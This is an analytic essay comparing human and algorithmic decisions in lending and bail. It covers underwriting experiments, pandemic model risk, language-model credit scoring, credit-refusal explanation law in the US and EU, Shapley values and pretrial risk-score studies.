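Jansen and colleagues think that people struggle to weigh many facts at once. They defined a complex loan as one whose outcome is hard to forecast, measured by a default model's errors on similar loans from the 15 years before the experiment. The machine's lead was larger on more complex loans. But the guidelines set rates by tier, so two borrowers at opposite ends of a tier got the same rate, however well the underwriter understood the difference between them. The experiment therefore compares two procedures, and finer tiers for the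 human underwriters might have narrowed the gap.

The underwriters' interests also conflicted with the lender's. They earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed, according to *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte's (2021) discussion slides on an early version of the study. In the example above, a loan with a 20% default risk costs the lender $600 on average, but the underwriter who approves it still collects the $41.

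The conflict was sharpest for loans at 125% of the car's value. Above that threshold, the lender required special approval and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers, which made a bid less likely to win. Jansen and colleagues found that human-underwritten loans clustered just below the threshold, with riskier borrowers and lower rates than the machine-underwritten loans there. Just below the threshold, the machine-underwritten loans defaulted within 36 months about 8 percentage points less often than the human-underwritten ones, and their profit advantage grew to 7.5 points.

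Indarte asked whether complexity and incentives are separate explanations, since complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. She suggested checking whether the humans beat the machine at maximising their own pay. If they did, a better pay scheme might recover much of the lost profit without replacing anyone.

The clustering also weakens the claim that human reasoning is easier to trust. An underwriter could truthfully say that a loan at 124.9% met the guidelines without mentioning her commission. The equation earned no commission, and the lender could inspect its weights, so the more accurate decider was also easier for the lender to examine. Borrowers did not benefit from this, because neither they nor the dealers knew about the experiment, and a refused buyer could not have known whether to question a person or an equation. The lender could identify an underwriter who kept placing risky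 loans just under the limit and hold her responsible. With a bad equation, it would have to find whoever built or approved it. Jansen and colleagues measured neither the trustworthiness of the reasoning nor responsibility.

### Whose interest the figures serve

Part of the 10.2% came from higher prices, as the machine's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average. On a loan of $17,800 over 69 months, about the average in the experiment, that adds roughly $4.50 a month, or $300 over the term. This money is a transfer from the borrower to the lender, and collecting it requires no skill at prediction.

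The default rate is a closer measure of accuracy. It fell even though higher payments should, if anything, cause more defaults. This suggests that the machine was better at choosing borrowers or matching terms to risk. Some borrowers benefited too, since 16 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans should mean fewer repossessed cars.

But the default rate covers only people who got a loan. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so the data don't show how many sound borrowers either side turned away. This result is unlikely to come from one side lowering its default rate by refusing more people, because the two sides funded similar numbers of loans. Still, the shop owner from the bank example would not appear in either headline figure. The approval rule also gives no weight to the loss of her shop. It counts a wrongful refusal only as $1,500 of lost income for the lender.

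Lenders can predict defaults better without charging borrowers more. *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey, found that banks that used AI more had fewer defaults among distant small-business borrowers and charged them lower rates.

### Lending during the COVID-19 shock

The car-loan data end in July 2019, before the pandemic. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, asks whether human underwriters protect a lender when conditions no longer resemble the training data. Khoei uses the term "model risk" for the danger that a model will make errors during a shock because its training data contain nothing like it.

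Khoei used 4.5 million new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022, each labelled as automated or human. Capital One and Ford Credit automate almost every decision, while Nissan's finance arm leaves more than half to people. Lenders tend to approve clean applications automatically and pass doubtful ones to an analyst, so simply comparing the two groups of loans would be unfair. Khoei instead looked at credit scores where a lender's use of automation changed abruptly. At Nissan, automation became 16 percentage points more likely at a score of 720. At Volkswagen, it became 20 points more likely at 660 and 24 points more likely at 700. Borrowers just above and just below these scores are otherwise much alike.

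Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults. Afterwards, the automated loans' default rate within 36 months was an estimated 14.3 percentage points higher. The evidence supports the direction of this effect better than its size. The estimate is too imprecise to rely on, since the margin of error runs from about 2.5 to 26 points and only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months.

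Khoei's comparison of whole lenders gives a more believable figure. Defaults within 36 months rose 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people, and the early defaults rose mainly among borrowers with below-median credit scores. But the two groups of lenders already had different customers before the pandemic, when 2.2% of loans at the automated lenders defaulted within 36 months, against 8.3% at the mixed ones. Khoei adjusts for credit score and income, but government relief may have helped the mixed lenders' weaker customers most, which would account for some of the 2.6-point difference.

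Automated loans also became larger relative to the car's value than human-underwritten ones. Khoei thinks the humans tightened their terms because they expected layoffs and knew that relief payments had inflated credit scores. This is plausible, but the data include only the loan terms, not the underwriters' reasons. The gap in defaults later narrowed, which she attributes to lenders retraining their models.

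Tests of newer models suggest that retraining matters. In *DefaultGNN* (2026), standard models trained on company data from 2018 got markedly worse at predicting defaults over the next five years. The study's own model declined less, and training it on three successive years of data returned it to about its original accuracy. The loss can also be small, as in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), where the three models ranked later borrowers only somewhat less well than earlier ones.

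Keeping a few underwriters is a weak safeguard if they have no time to review more loans. Khoei estimates that lenders moved only 2.6 percentage points of their loans from automated to human review during the pandemic. Existing staff were already busy, and new underwriters take a long time to train.

### What loan officers add to a score

Jansen and colleagues compared people with a machine that replaced them, whereas *Why Hire Loan Officers?* (Wang, 2014) compared officers who had credit scores with an algorithm working alone. The data came from about 32,000 borrowers at a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans to households and small businesses between 2010 and 2013. Officers read the whole file, including references, notes and photographs, and decided how much to lend. The algorithm used only hard information, meaning standardised facts such as income and credit scores.

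The average officer added just over $35 of profit per loan and cost about $11 in pay, although some officers were unprofitable. Wang had given the algorithm more than 700 facts about each borrower and calibrated it on the actual repayments of the same loans, an advantage no real lender could have. The officers probably added some value, but the algorithm's profits are calculated, because the lender never tested the two side by side.

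*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a modern system. It examines 18,490 loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The lender was fully automated from 2021 until mid-2023. It then brought loan officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the system could no longer offset high risk by charging high rates. The AI now recommends terms, and an officer decides after talking to the applicant online for about half an hour.

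The officers lent an average of 161,846 yuan at 14.5%, while the AI had recommended an average of 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. Average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the AI. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. The changes helped more when an officer recorded information such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit. They helped less when the officer and borrower shared a home town, when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues, or at the busiest hours.

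These profits are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because most of the difference came from loan size and the estimate for the AI assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on its terms. The officers may simply have been willing to lend more to people who were going to repay anyway.

### Language models as underwriters

Language models could in principle read the notes and explanations that older credit models ignore, but they have mostly done worse than conventional methods at predicting default from ordinary borrower data. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, got an AUC of 0.505 from GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt, against 0.643 for XGBoost. With better prompts that included XGBoost's predictions, GPT-3.5 reached 0.627. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, got 0.72 from a language model on credit-card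 borrowers, against 0.79 for a conventional model. However, the language model found 47% of the defaulters, more than any other single model they tried. In *V4FinBench* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B was far behind XGBoost at predicting company bankruptcies and close to chance at longer horizons. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

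Language models may be better used to analyse written text. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) used the reports that loan officers write after visiting small businesses, and found that officers tend to write more about loans they consider safe. A model can learn from such reports, but someone still has to make the visit. Applicants can also use language models, which significantly improve the writing and perceived quality of loan applications, according to *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026). If every application reads well, lenders will learn less about applicants from good writing.

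### Why the findings can all be true

An officer can be worse than a model at combining facts and still improve its decisions by supplying a fact it lacks. Suppose the model estimates a shop owner's default risk at 18%, above the 14.3% cutoff, and the officer learns in the interview that she has just signed a two-year supply contract. If that lowers her risk to 10%, overruling the model earns the lender $450 on average. An officer who overrules the model without learning anything new will usually lose the lender money. Underwriters have more to discover about small businesses with sparse financial records than about car loans, which mostly involve standard facts and leave the lender a car to repossess.

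Khoei's results also fit the experiment better than they first appear to. Her cutoffs lie at fairly good credit scores, where Jansen and colleagues found less difference between people and the equation, so a tie between human and automated lenders before the pandemic is unsurprising. The equation had its largest lead on risky borrowers in normal years, and automated lenders suffered most on the same group in the pandemic. Risky borrowers' applications contain many facts that an equation can weigh consistently, but their jobs are also among the first to go in a crisis, when the old weights produce misleading predictions.

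If automation lowers defaults by 1.6 percentage points in normal times and, taking Khoei's lender-level estimate as the full effect, raises them by 2.6 points in a crisis, it would still reduce defaults overall unless more than about 38% of loans were made in a crisis. This is only a rough illustration, because the two numbers come from different lenders and borrowers. It also ignores timing. The extra defaults would arrive together, when the lender could least afford them, and a lender that had laid off its underwriters in good years could not replace them quickly.

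## The refused borrower's right to reasons

The shop owner whom the bank wrongly refused wanted to know what the refusal was based on and who was responsible for it. American and European law both give her some right to an answer. Credit is a good test of trustworthy reasoning as a ground for delegation, because American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before they used complex models. The law requires much less of lenders on accuracy. An American bank may turn down a sound borrower as long as it states its real reasons and doesn't discriminate. On responsibility, the law makes the lender liable for certain wrongs, whether or not anyone at the bank deserves blame.

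### The letter from an American bank

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics in both business and consumer lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the bank has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the shop owner of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her she can request them within 60 days. A business with revenue above $1 million in the previous year gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

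A bank that refuses a borrower a loan cannot simply write that she missed its qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the bank marked her down for the age of her car, it has to say so, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

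Human decision-makers face the same standard. If a loan officer refused a borrower, the reasons must relate to factors in her record that the officer actually reviewed. If she was refused because she failed the automated score, the reasons must come from the score. If her score fell in a borderline range and an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both. So the bank cannot reject her by automated score and then give an officer's more presentable reasons.

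The bank must give a refused borrower its actual reasons, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The explanation can therefore be a faithful account of poor reasoning. She can correct a wrong address on file, but she has little in the letter to argue with if the bank gives her address far too much weight.

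### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. *Circular 2022-03* (2022) rejected the defence that a lender's technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The agency warned in a footnote that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model. The lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret.

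The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender may not tick the closest reason on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms if it isn't the real reason. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays.

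The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed no legal requirements, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed none of their own, and the 2023 one took its main rule from Regulation B's existing text on the sample forms. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists the notice rules among the parts of the regulation that a major revision left untouched. A lender still has to give accurate and specific reasons, and the notice rules have no exception for opaque models. But the withdrawal did remove the regulator's express statement that opacity is no excuse, so a refused borrower would have to argue that point from the regulation itself.

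### Three ways to find the main reason

Suppose the bank uses a scorecard with three factors and a passing mark of 90. The shop owner gets 20 of 60 points for credit use (how much of her available credit she has drawn), 35 of 50 for the length of her credit history and 10 of 40 for recent applications for credit. Her total is 65, so the bank refuses her. The main reason for the refusal depends on what the bank compares her points with. In the table, the number in brackets is how far she falls short.

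| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who barely passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Credit use | 20 | 60 (40) | 30 (10) | 31 (11) |
| Length of history | 35 | 50 (15) | 45 (10) | 42 (7) |
| Recent applications | 10 | 40 (30) | 38 (28) | 19 (9) |
| Total | 65 | 150 (85) | 113 (48) | 92 (27) |

Her main problem is credit use if the benchmark is the maximum. If the benchmark is all applicants, it is recent applications by a wide margin, because almost everyone else does well on that factor. If the benchmark is people who barely passed, it is credit use again, but only by a small margin.

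The CFPB commentary accepts both comparisons with averages, as well as any other method whose results are substantially similar to either. The bank can therefore choose between two approved methods that give different results for this borrower. With three factors, it could avoid the problem by listing them all. If its model had hundreds of inputs, the bank would have to leave most of them out, and its choice of comparison would determine which ones the borrower hears about.

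All three answers describe the scorecard correctly, but they explain different things. Comparing her score with the maximum explains why it wasn't perfect, which she probably never expected it to be. Comparing her with the average applicant explains why she did worse than most people. Comparing her with the applicants who barely passed comes closest to explaining what she wants to know, which is why they got a loan and she didn't.

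Even that comparison doesn't show her what to change. She needs 25 more points to get the loan. She could gain up to 40 by reducing her credit use or up to 30 by making no new applications for a while, but a longer history would add at most 15. If the bank's letter listed length of history first, it would name a real factor, but improving that factor alone could not get her the loan.

### Shapley values for opaque models

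On a scorecard, each factor adds a fixed number of points regardless of the others. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so lenders can't read each factor's contribution from a list of points. They can instead use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

The calculation starts from a reference applicant and changes that applicant's factors to the borrower's own values, one at a time. After each change it records how much the model's output moved. The size of each step can depend on the order, so the method goes through every possible order and averages the results. For factor *i* among *n* factors, the Shapley value is

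*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors, |*S*| is the number of factors in that set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the factors in *S* have the borrower's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a model uses two factors, credit use and the number of recent applications. A reference applicant who is low on both has a 10% risk of default. High credit use alone raises the risk to 14%, and many recent applications alone raise it to 12%. The shop owner has both, and her risk is 24%. If credit use changes first, it adds 4 percentage points and recent applications then add 10. If recent applications change first, they add 2 points and credit use then adds 12. Averaged over the two orders,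 credit use adds 8 points and recent applications add 6. Together they account for the 14-point difference between her risk and the reference applicant's, and credit use is the main reason.

Now suppose the lender approves anyone with a risk below 14.3%, the break-even point in the earlier lending example, and compares her with a borrower who barely passed, with a risk of 14%, high credit use and few recent applications. Credit use is the same for both, so its Shapley value is zero, and recent applications account for all 10 points of the difference in risk. The main reason for her refusal has switched from credit use to recent applications, although neither she nor the model has changed.

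The same choice therefore arises with opaque models, but it is less visible. For a scorecard that simply adds points, the Shapley values relative to the average applicant are the shortfalls in the table (−10, −10 and −28). Software often computes Shapley values against a sample of past applicants, so whoever picks the sample also decides which applicants the borrower is compared with in the explanation.

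With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations, so programs often estimate the values or use shortcuts that work only for certain kinds of model. Some combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a borrower with ten years of mortgage payments who opened her first account last year. The lender can avoid these by filling in values typical of similar applicants, but if a factor the model never uses is correlated with one it does use, the calculation may then assign importance to the unused factor. An American lender that copied such a factor into its letter would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored.

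An exact Shapley value is faithful in a limited sense, because it correctly measures how much a factor contributes to the difference between the model's output and a chosen reference, under chosen rules. It doesn't show how the model reached that output or whether the model was right to count the factor.

### The European borrower

Suppose the shop owner had applied in Germany, in her own name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A lender may still make such a decision in some circumstances, for instance if it is necessary for a contract, but must then let her ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

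German banks often rely on a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, and this used to leave borrowers with nobody to ask for an explanation. In the case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, a lender had refused an applicant after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision, but the lender could hardly explain a score that someone else had calculated.

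The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) takes this to mean that a process remains automated when a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. The law may therefore treat a bank's process as fully automated even if the bank presents it as decision support.

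In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet used and how. The firm could show how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the firm claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's.

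The shop owner would learn more from this than from an American letter. The American bank need only cite "recent applications", whereas a European firm might have to explain that with fewer applications her estimated risk would have been 14% and the bank would have approved the loan. But this right applies only to automated decisions. If a German loan officer really weighs the case and refuses her, the GDPR does not entitle her to the same explanation, while the American duty covers both human and automated refusals. A 2023 EU directive gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, but it does not cover business loans.

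The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It also entitles people to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Under the Act as passed, the high-risk duties start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

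### Whether a lender should use a model it cannot explain

These laws regulate explanations but do not ban opaque models. Some philosophers go further and defend the explainability thesis, which says that decision-makers should often not rely on opaque models at all when the stakes are high. Buijsman brings together several arguments for it. Kate Vredenburgh argues from informed self-advocacy, for which people need explanations so they can plan ahead under a system of rules and later hold someone to account for mistakes or unfairness. The shop owner needs to know whether to pay down her debts before applying again, and whether the bank misread her accounts. Seth Lazar argues that whoever runs such a system holds power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if those subject to it can check it. Neither argument depends on explanations leading to better loans.

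Opponents reply that reliability is enough. Durán and Jongsma think a doctor may trust an opaque system if it is the product of a reliable process, but they require more than good test results. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail even if it scored well, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. This requirement is sensible, but it restores part of the case for trustworthy reasoning, because somebody has to know which considerations the system relies on before an expert can judge whether they are relevant.

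Maya Krishnan argues that lenders can detect discrimination without explanations, by comparing results across groups. Others propose publishing a system's goals, error rates and known biases. Both measures would help a regulator decide whether the bank should use the model. But a model that is fair and accurate overall may still have got the shop owner's case wrong, which is why Buijsman argues against relying on general transparency alone.

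A practical weakness of the thesis is also that current explanations often don't help the people who receive them. In several experiments that Buijsman reviews, showing people the importance of each factor, or how a different input would change the output, did little to improve their performance and made them no better at predicting what the system would do. Buijsman concludes that these methods fail to explain the systems, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a real explanation would do. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce overreliance in a few studies. A bank that puts Shapley values on an officer's screen may therefore satisfy an auditor without making the officer any better at catching errors.

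If no adequate explanation exists, a strict version of the thesis would rule out opaque models in lending. Buijsman avoids this by arguing that an institution must be able to explain the decision, which does not always require explaining the AI. The AI's role in the decision matters most. The riskiest arrangement is when the AI's output is nearly the same as the final decision and a human checks it.

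In one alternative, a health insurer uses AI to screen claims and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees assess the rest without AI advice, so every customer whose claim the insurer rejects can talk to someone who knows the reasons. In another example, a hospital's AI suggests which tests would most reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors then make the diagnosis from tests they understand. A bank could copy the insurer by approving safe applicants automatically and having officers judge everyone else, or copy the hospital by using AI to suggest which documents to request.

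This is an attractive solution to the problem of reasons, but it has drawbacks in lending. In the car-loan experiment, the equation outperformed human underwriters most among the riskiest borrowers, the people the bank would now send to officers. Some of them would get a clear explanation but a worse decision. The officers would also know that the machine had approved no one in their queue, and this alone could make them suspicious. Buijsman can reasonably say that nobody needs to contest an insurance claim that the insurer has paid, but a borrower whom the machine approves at 19% interest may well want to know why she didn't get 12%.

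Buijsman also concedes that there is no argument from outcomes against an opaque system if it still leads to better results once all the problems of human oversight are taken into account. The case for an explainable refusal then depends on what the bank owes the borrower apart from accuracy. The bank could answer that it owes her less than a court owes a defendant, since she can apply elsewhere. That answer is weaker if every bank in town buys the same score.

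### What reviewers in German banks do

Buijsman's proposal depends on officers who use their own judgement. To find out what people in lending do, Züger and colleagues held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million in Germany. It records how people described the work, but did not measure how often reviewers changed a decision or whether they were right to do so.

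The banks' systems rate each application green, yellow or red. Front-desk staff should generally approve green applications and reject red ones. When the system has no clear recommendation, it rates the application yellow, and a risk analyst reviews it and can decide largely independently. Yellow cases therefore resemble the arrangement that Buijsman favours, unlike red ones, where the person at the desk mostly passes on the system's answer.

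Staff can also bypass the system when a case does not fit its data fields. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled a couple on parental leave whose home loan went through only because an employee processed it manually. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and propose adding it to the roles that legal scholars assign to humans in automated processes. Human reasoning has its clearest advantage in these cases, because the officer can point to a relevant fact that the system had no way to record.

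The same freedom can hurt borrowers, since the person deciding may have bad reasons or none. An adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound business because another firm in its sector had once defaulted. A researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if an employee had a bad feeling about it. Such a refusal would be hard to reconcile with Regulation B, which requires reasons that relate to factors in the applicant's record.

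According to the interviewees, the systems followed rules set by management and did not use machine learning, although the credit agency's score came from outside. Some of the staff who used them every day still called them AI and overestimated what they could do. Even when a lender's model is transparent, the borrower may be dealing with someone who can't explain it.

Züger and colleagues also suggest that bank reviewers who fear serious consequences for a single bad decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. If so, holding individual reviewers responsible could make them less useful as a check, because following the recommendation is safest for them. Legal scholars cited in the study warn that companies sometimes add a human mainly to have someone to hold liable.

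### Who answers for the refusal

In American law, the lender must give the reasons, even if another company built the model. This rule determines who must answer the shop owner, but not who is to blame. If the bank gave accurate reasons and treated her like other applicants, it has met its duties under the Act, and its mistake about her ability to repay does not by itself entitle her to compensation. If it gave false reasons, she has a claim against the bank, even if no employee behaved badly.

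Discrimination law used to go further. From 1977, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, or the "effects test". A lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group more, even unintentionally, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. Suppose a model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while another model predicts defaults equally well and approves 52% of the Black applicants. A lender that kept the first model could be liable under the effects test.

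A Massachusetts settlement shows how this reasoning can apply to AI. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender. The law firm Steptoe reports that the alleged violations stemmed partly from AI models that could disproportionately harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The settlement sets no precedent because it is not a court ruling. Still, the company paid for a risk that its models created, and the state did not need to find an employee who meant to discriminate.

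The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule issued on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the agency reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics as not covering effects. It also worries that lenders could avoid liability only by balancing race in ways that might be unconstitutional. NCLC replies that the Supreme Court approved effects claims in employment law under similar wording, and that Congress had that decision in mind when it wrote the credit law.

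Under the new rule, a neutral factor is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. This fits badly with machine learning, where training can select a proxy without anyone choosing it. The result looks much like a responsibility gap, since the model may harm a group of borrowers although no one had the intention the rule requires. The effects test made the lender liable for such harms without assigning blame, which gave the lender a reason to look for a better model.

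The new rule also weakens Krishnan's argument that outcome data can replace explanations, because somebody has to check the data. Two days after the rule took effect, the CFPB removed disparate impact from its examiners' procedures, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* (2026). In another rule, issued on May 1, it dropped prices and reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders must report, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The shop owner can still get the reasons for her own denial, but it will be harder for anyone to notice when lenders repeatedly give the same reason to people like her.

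Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the rule. Illinois has enacted a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions (Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update*, 2026), and 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their support for such protections (Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends*, 2026).

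Opponents have also challenged the rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on October 29 with help from lawyers at NCLC, which announced it in Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

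Until a court rules, a borrower's legal options depend largely on where they live. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though these statutes may not all cover unintended effects. A Mississippi borrower who thinks a lender's model is unfair to Black borrowers, but cannot show that anyone intended this, would have to persuade a federal judge that the CFPB has misread the Act.

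## Risk algorithms compared with judges in bail decisions

A defendant jailed before trial may lose his job or home before any court has decided whether he is guilty. Bail is a good test of accuracy as a ground for delegation because, under American law, judges are supposed to base the decision largely on a prediction, and many now see a risk score when they make it. Studies of these scores seem to conflict. In one large city, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm acting alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did.

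### What a bail judge has to predict

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until his trial. She can release him on his promise to return, require him to deposit money first (cash bail), or keep him in jail. She has to predict what he will do if released, and the relevant risks vary by place. In New York City, judges predict whether he will fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Elsewhere, they also consider the chance of a new arrest.

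These predictions are hard to check because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court. Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 she releases fail to appear. Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have returned to court, so she could have made anywhere from 14 mistakes, if none would have, to 44, if all would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decisions they want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can see. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

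The problem also affects the algorithm's training data. If judges release people with long criminal records only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, people with long records will look safer in the data than they are.

### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues worked around part of this problem. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Some judges there release many more defendants than others, but judges get their cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

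Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 because they know whether each of them missed court and don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. The algorithm ranks the 90 by risk, and the researchers treat the ten riskiest as jailed, which leaves 80 released, as many as the strict judge released. If six of those ten had missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80. The algorithm has therefore chosen the extra ten people to jail better than the strict judge did.

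This method can only test jailing more people, not releasing someone whom even the lenient judge jailed. For their best-known figures, Kleinberg and colleagues let the algorithm re-rank all defendants, so they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from released ones with similar records. In this simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. The estimates would be too high if judges had jailed people for good reasons missing from the records, and the researchers checked how much the gains would shrink in that case.

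Those figures are from 2018 and describe a rule that no court used. Later work supports the finding that judges make avoidable mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't show that the other 80% predict well.

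In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a city that scores defendants by adding up points for things like age and prior convictions. These scores predicted misconduct about as well as the kind of model Kleinberg and colleagues used. A court may therefore lose little accuracy by using a scorecard that a defence lawyer can check by hand.

The simulation also assumed that the algorithm's choices would take effect. In practice, judges get the score as advice and can ignore it, and a simulation cannot predict how they will use the score.

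### The Dane County trial

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a simple score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *Triage Score*. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It rates the risk that he will miss court and the risk that he will be arrested again, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. Each jurisdiction then uses its own rules to turn these ratings into a bail recommendation.

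Dane County tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the test as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The judge received the PSA in a random half of first hearings. She could choose a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, or cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

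Releasing a defendant on a signature bond counted as an error if police arrested him again. Requiring cash bail counted as an error if he would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which nobody can observe directly.

Random assignment still made it possible to measure the change in needless bail. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, *N*, would stay out of trouble if released. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these harmless defendants and needlessly demands cash from the other *N* − 600. With the PSA, she gives signature bonds to 620 and needlessly demands cash from *N* − 620. The PSA has therefore prevented 20 needless bail decisions, whatever *N* is.

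The calculation assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. Lawyers on both sides also saw the PSA, so some defendants may have learned their scores, but this probably had little effect on their behaviour.

The PSA made little difference to the judge's accuracy. Her decisions differed from its recommendations in 30% of cases without it and in about 25% with it, but neither kind of error changed significantly, nor did the total.

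The PSA never decided a case on its own, so its performance alone is harder to establish. The researchers know what defendants did when the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash. However, in about 9% of the cases she decided without seeing the PSA, she demanded cash when it would have recommended a signature bond, and the researchers do not know what those defendants would have done on one. They therefore calculated the best and worst results that following the PSA could have produced. Even the best result involved demanding cash needlessly more often than the judge did. There was no clear difference in how often people were released and then arrested again.

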